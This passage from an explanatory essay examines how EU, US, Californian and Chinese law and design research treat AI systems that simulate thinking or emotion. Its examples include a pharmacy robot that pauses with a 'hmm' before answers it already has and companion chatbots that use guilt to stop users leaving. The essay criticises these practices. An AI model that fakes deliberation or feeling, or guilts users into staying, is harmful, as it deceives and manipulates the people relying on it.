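The delayed rules for high-risk systems could matter more, because they require companies to design these systems so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. A thoughtful look that discouraged an overseer from checking the output would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. But the rule protects overseers, such as pharmacists, and not customers.

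Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the high-risk requirements for AI in machinery, including robots that count as machinery, will move into the EU's machinery regulation, where they should apply by 2 August 2028.

### When a pause helps to sell something

Consumer law does not require significant harm, so it may be a more practical way to challenge a misleading pause. EU law forbids companies to mislead the average consumer about a product's main characteristics if this is likely to lead to a purchase or other commercial decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made. These rules apply even when the use of AI is obvious, as the European Commission points out in its guidelines on Article 50.

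If a pharmacy robot pauses as if weighing a customer's needs and then recommends the most expensive painkiller, the pause may help make the sale. But when she only asks about tablets she bought last week, and the robot's answer leads her not to ask the pharmacist, she probably isn't making a commercial decision. Because consumer law deals with commercial decisions, it could protect her more easily from losing money than from harm to her health.

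In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. A company would clearly risk FTC action if it advertised a robot as thinking carefully about each question and showed it frowning before giving answers it already had.

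In 1965 the US Supreme Court sided with the FTC over a television advertisement in which a razor appeared to shave sandpaper after an application of shaving cream. The "sandpaper" was Plexiglas sprinkled with sand. The court held that presenting a mock-up as a real test was deceptive, even if the cream could do what the advertisement claimed. A scripted frown in an advertisement for a robot's reasoning could be deceptive for the same reason. The argument would be weaker for the "hmm" at the pharmacy counter, because it is not openly presented as proof of anything.

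### California and China

California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A company that clearly discloses the bot is not liable. A robot at a pharmacy counter would not break this law, because nobody mistakes it for a person and it is probably not "online".

The state's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which could include a robot at home. The operator must notify users that the system is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was. Users the operator knows are minors must also get a reminder at least every three hours to take a break, which must repeat that the chatbot is not human. The law's definition of a companion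 chatbot includes humanlike features, but the law does not require anyone to explain them. It excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, so it would not normally cover the pharmacy robot.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for services that imitate human personality, ways of thinking and styles of communication while interacting emotionally with users. The draft required providers to tell users clearly that they were dealing with AI, and to remind them if they showed signs of dependence or used the service continuously for more than two hours. A companion robot's thinking pause would imitate a human way of thinking, but providers only had to remind users that the service was AI.

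Another part of the draft would have prohibited misleading information or emotional traps that lead users to make unreasonable decisions. That wording could cover a pause that persuaded people to accept bad advice, but only in services that interact emotionally with users. A robot that simply answers questions about tablets may not interact that way.

### Thirty-seven dark patterns

Design researchers use the term "dark pattern" more broadly than lawyers do. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), published in May by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, sorts 37 of them into five groups, covering personal data, misleading information, lost autonomy, false emotional connection and spending.

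Several entries cover simulated feeling. "Playacting" covers a chatbot that "pretends to have memories, emotions, or personal experiences", such as one that claims to have watched a film and liked it. "Obviously Faking Capabilities" covers behaviour that makes a system appear empathetic or understanding when it is not. Its example is the companion app Replika, which promised new users "a companion that truly cares". A robot's scripted tears would fit either entry.

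The taxonomy has no entry for simulated thinking and does not mention artificial delays, typing animations or thoughtful pauses. The pharmacy robot's "hmm" comes closest to "Obviously Faking Capabilities", because it may suggest that the robot understands a question better than it does. But the description fits poorly, because the robot may well be capable of extended processing and just not be using it at that moment.

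The omission of such pauses from the list is only weak evidence that they are harmless. Joshi and colleagues built the list by searching hundreds of dark patterns in earlier research and keeping those that could apply to chatbots. This method works well for finding known tricks in a new setting, but it can easily miss one that earlier researchers had not named. They also focused on chatbots used for social and emotional purposes, where declarations of love are a more pressing problem than two-second pauses.

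Their recommendations come closer than the laws do to calling for disclosure about individual cues. Under them, companies would tell users when simulated emotion is fictional, let users opt out, and offer a version without social and emotional features, possibly as the default. The advice could also apply to simulated thinking, but companies don't have to follow it.

### What developers ask of their own systems

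Companies that build AI models publish more about what their systems should say than about a robot's facial expressions or gaze. For example, OpenAI's advice on spoken fillers would discourage the pharmacy robot's "hmm" but not its upward glance.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models comes closer to requiring that signs of thought match actual thought. Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and the reasoning it writes before an answer should reflect the reasoning that actually drives its behaviour. The requirement about reasoning concerns text, so if a company used Claude in a robot with a silicone face, a separate program could still make the face look thoughtful after the model had finished.

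A company could close this gap in its contracts, for instance by forbidding customers to show a "thinking" display unless the model is running. The model's provider could support such a term by sending the robot a signal when reasoning starts and stops.

### Telling people what a cue means

Most of the binding rules on disclosure address the mistake of taking a machine for a human. The pharmacy's customers already know that the robot is a machine, but they may not know that it pauses before every answer, even when the answer is ready.

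The two kinds of disclosure differ in whether they change the likelihood ratio. A customer who reads the robot's pauses as she would a person's may raise her estimate that an answer took extended processing from 30% to 63%, like the listener in the earlier example. A sign reading "I am an AI" might change her starting estimate, but it gives her no reason to read the pauses differently. If she believes a sign reading "This robot pauses before every answer, even when it has finished working", she has no reason to treat a pause as evidence of processing, and her estimate stays at 30%.

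Evidence suggests that people keep responding to human cues after learning that a speaker is artificial. Chen and Yao's participants could see that they were watching a robot, but its hesitations still led them to remember refusals. Joshi and colleagues argue that dark patterns can influence people who are "fully aware that they are interacting with an AI chatbot". They cite a study of companion apps by De Freitas and others, which found that chatbots used guilt or the fear of missing out in 37% of the conversations that users tried to end. These tactics increased users' activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times.

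Those users did not necessarily believe the chatbot was hurt. De Freitas and colleagues attributed the extra engagement more to curiosity and anger than to enjoyment. A notice about what the chatbot really feels might do little to help someone who stays to argue with it.

An experiment suggests that more specific information can change children's beliefs about robots. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, Van Straten and colleagues (2020) had 144 children aged 8 and 9 interact with a Nao robot, some of whom learned that it lacked human capacities such as intelligence, self-consciousness and emotion. Those children saw the robot as less humanlike and trusted it less than the others did, but felt just as close to it. Earlier research had suggested that telling children only about a robot's mechanical nature did not have this effect.

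The contrast supports explaining what a robot lacks instead of only calling it a machine. But the children may partly have been repeating what they had just heard. The information also covered several capacities at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether explaining a single cue would work. The drop in trust is an improvement only if the children had trusted the robot too much to begin with.

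A pharmacy could test this more directly by showing some customers a sign identifying the robot as an AI, showing others a sign explaining the pause, and giving a third group a robot that answers without pausing. It could then count how many people in each group checked the advice with the pharmacist, and whether they checked the answers that were wrong.

Even if the second sign worked, people would have to see it at the right moment. A customer who read it may not remember it three months later, and a robot that explained its pause before every "hmm" would be tiresome, so it would be simpler to remove the "hmm".
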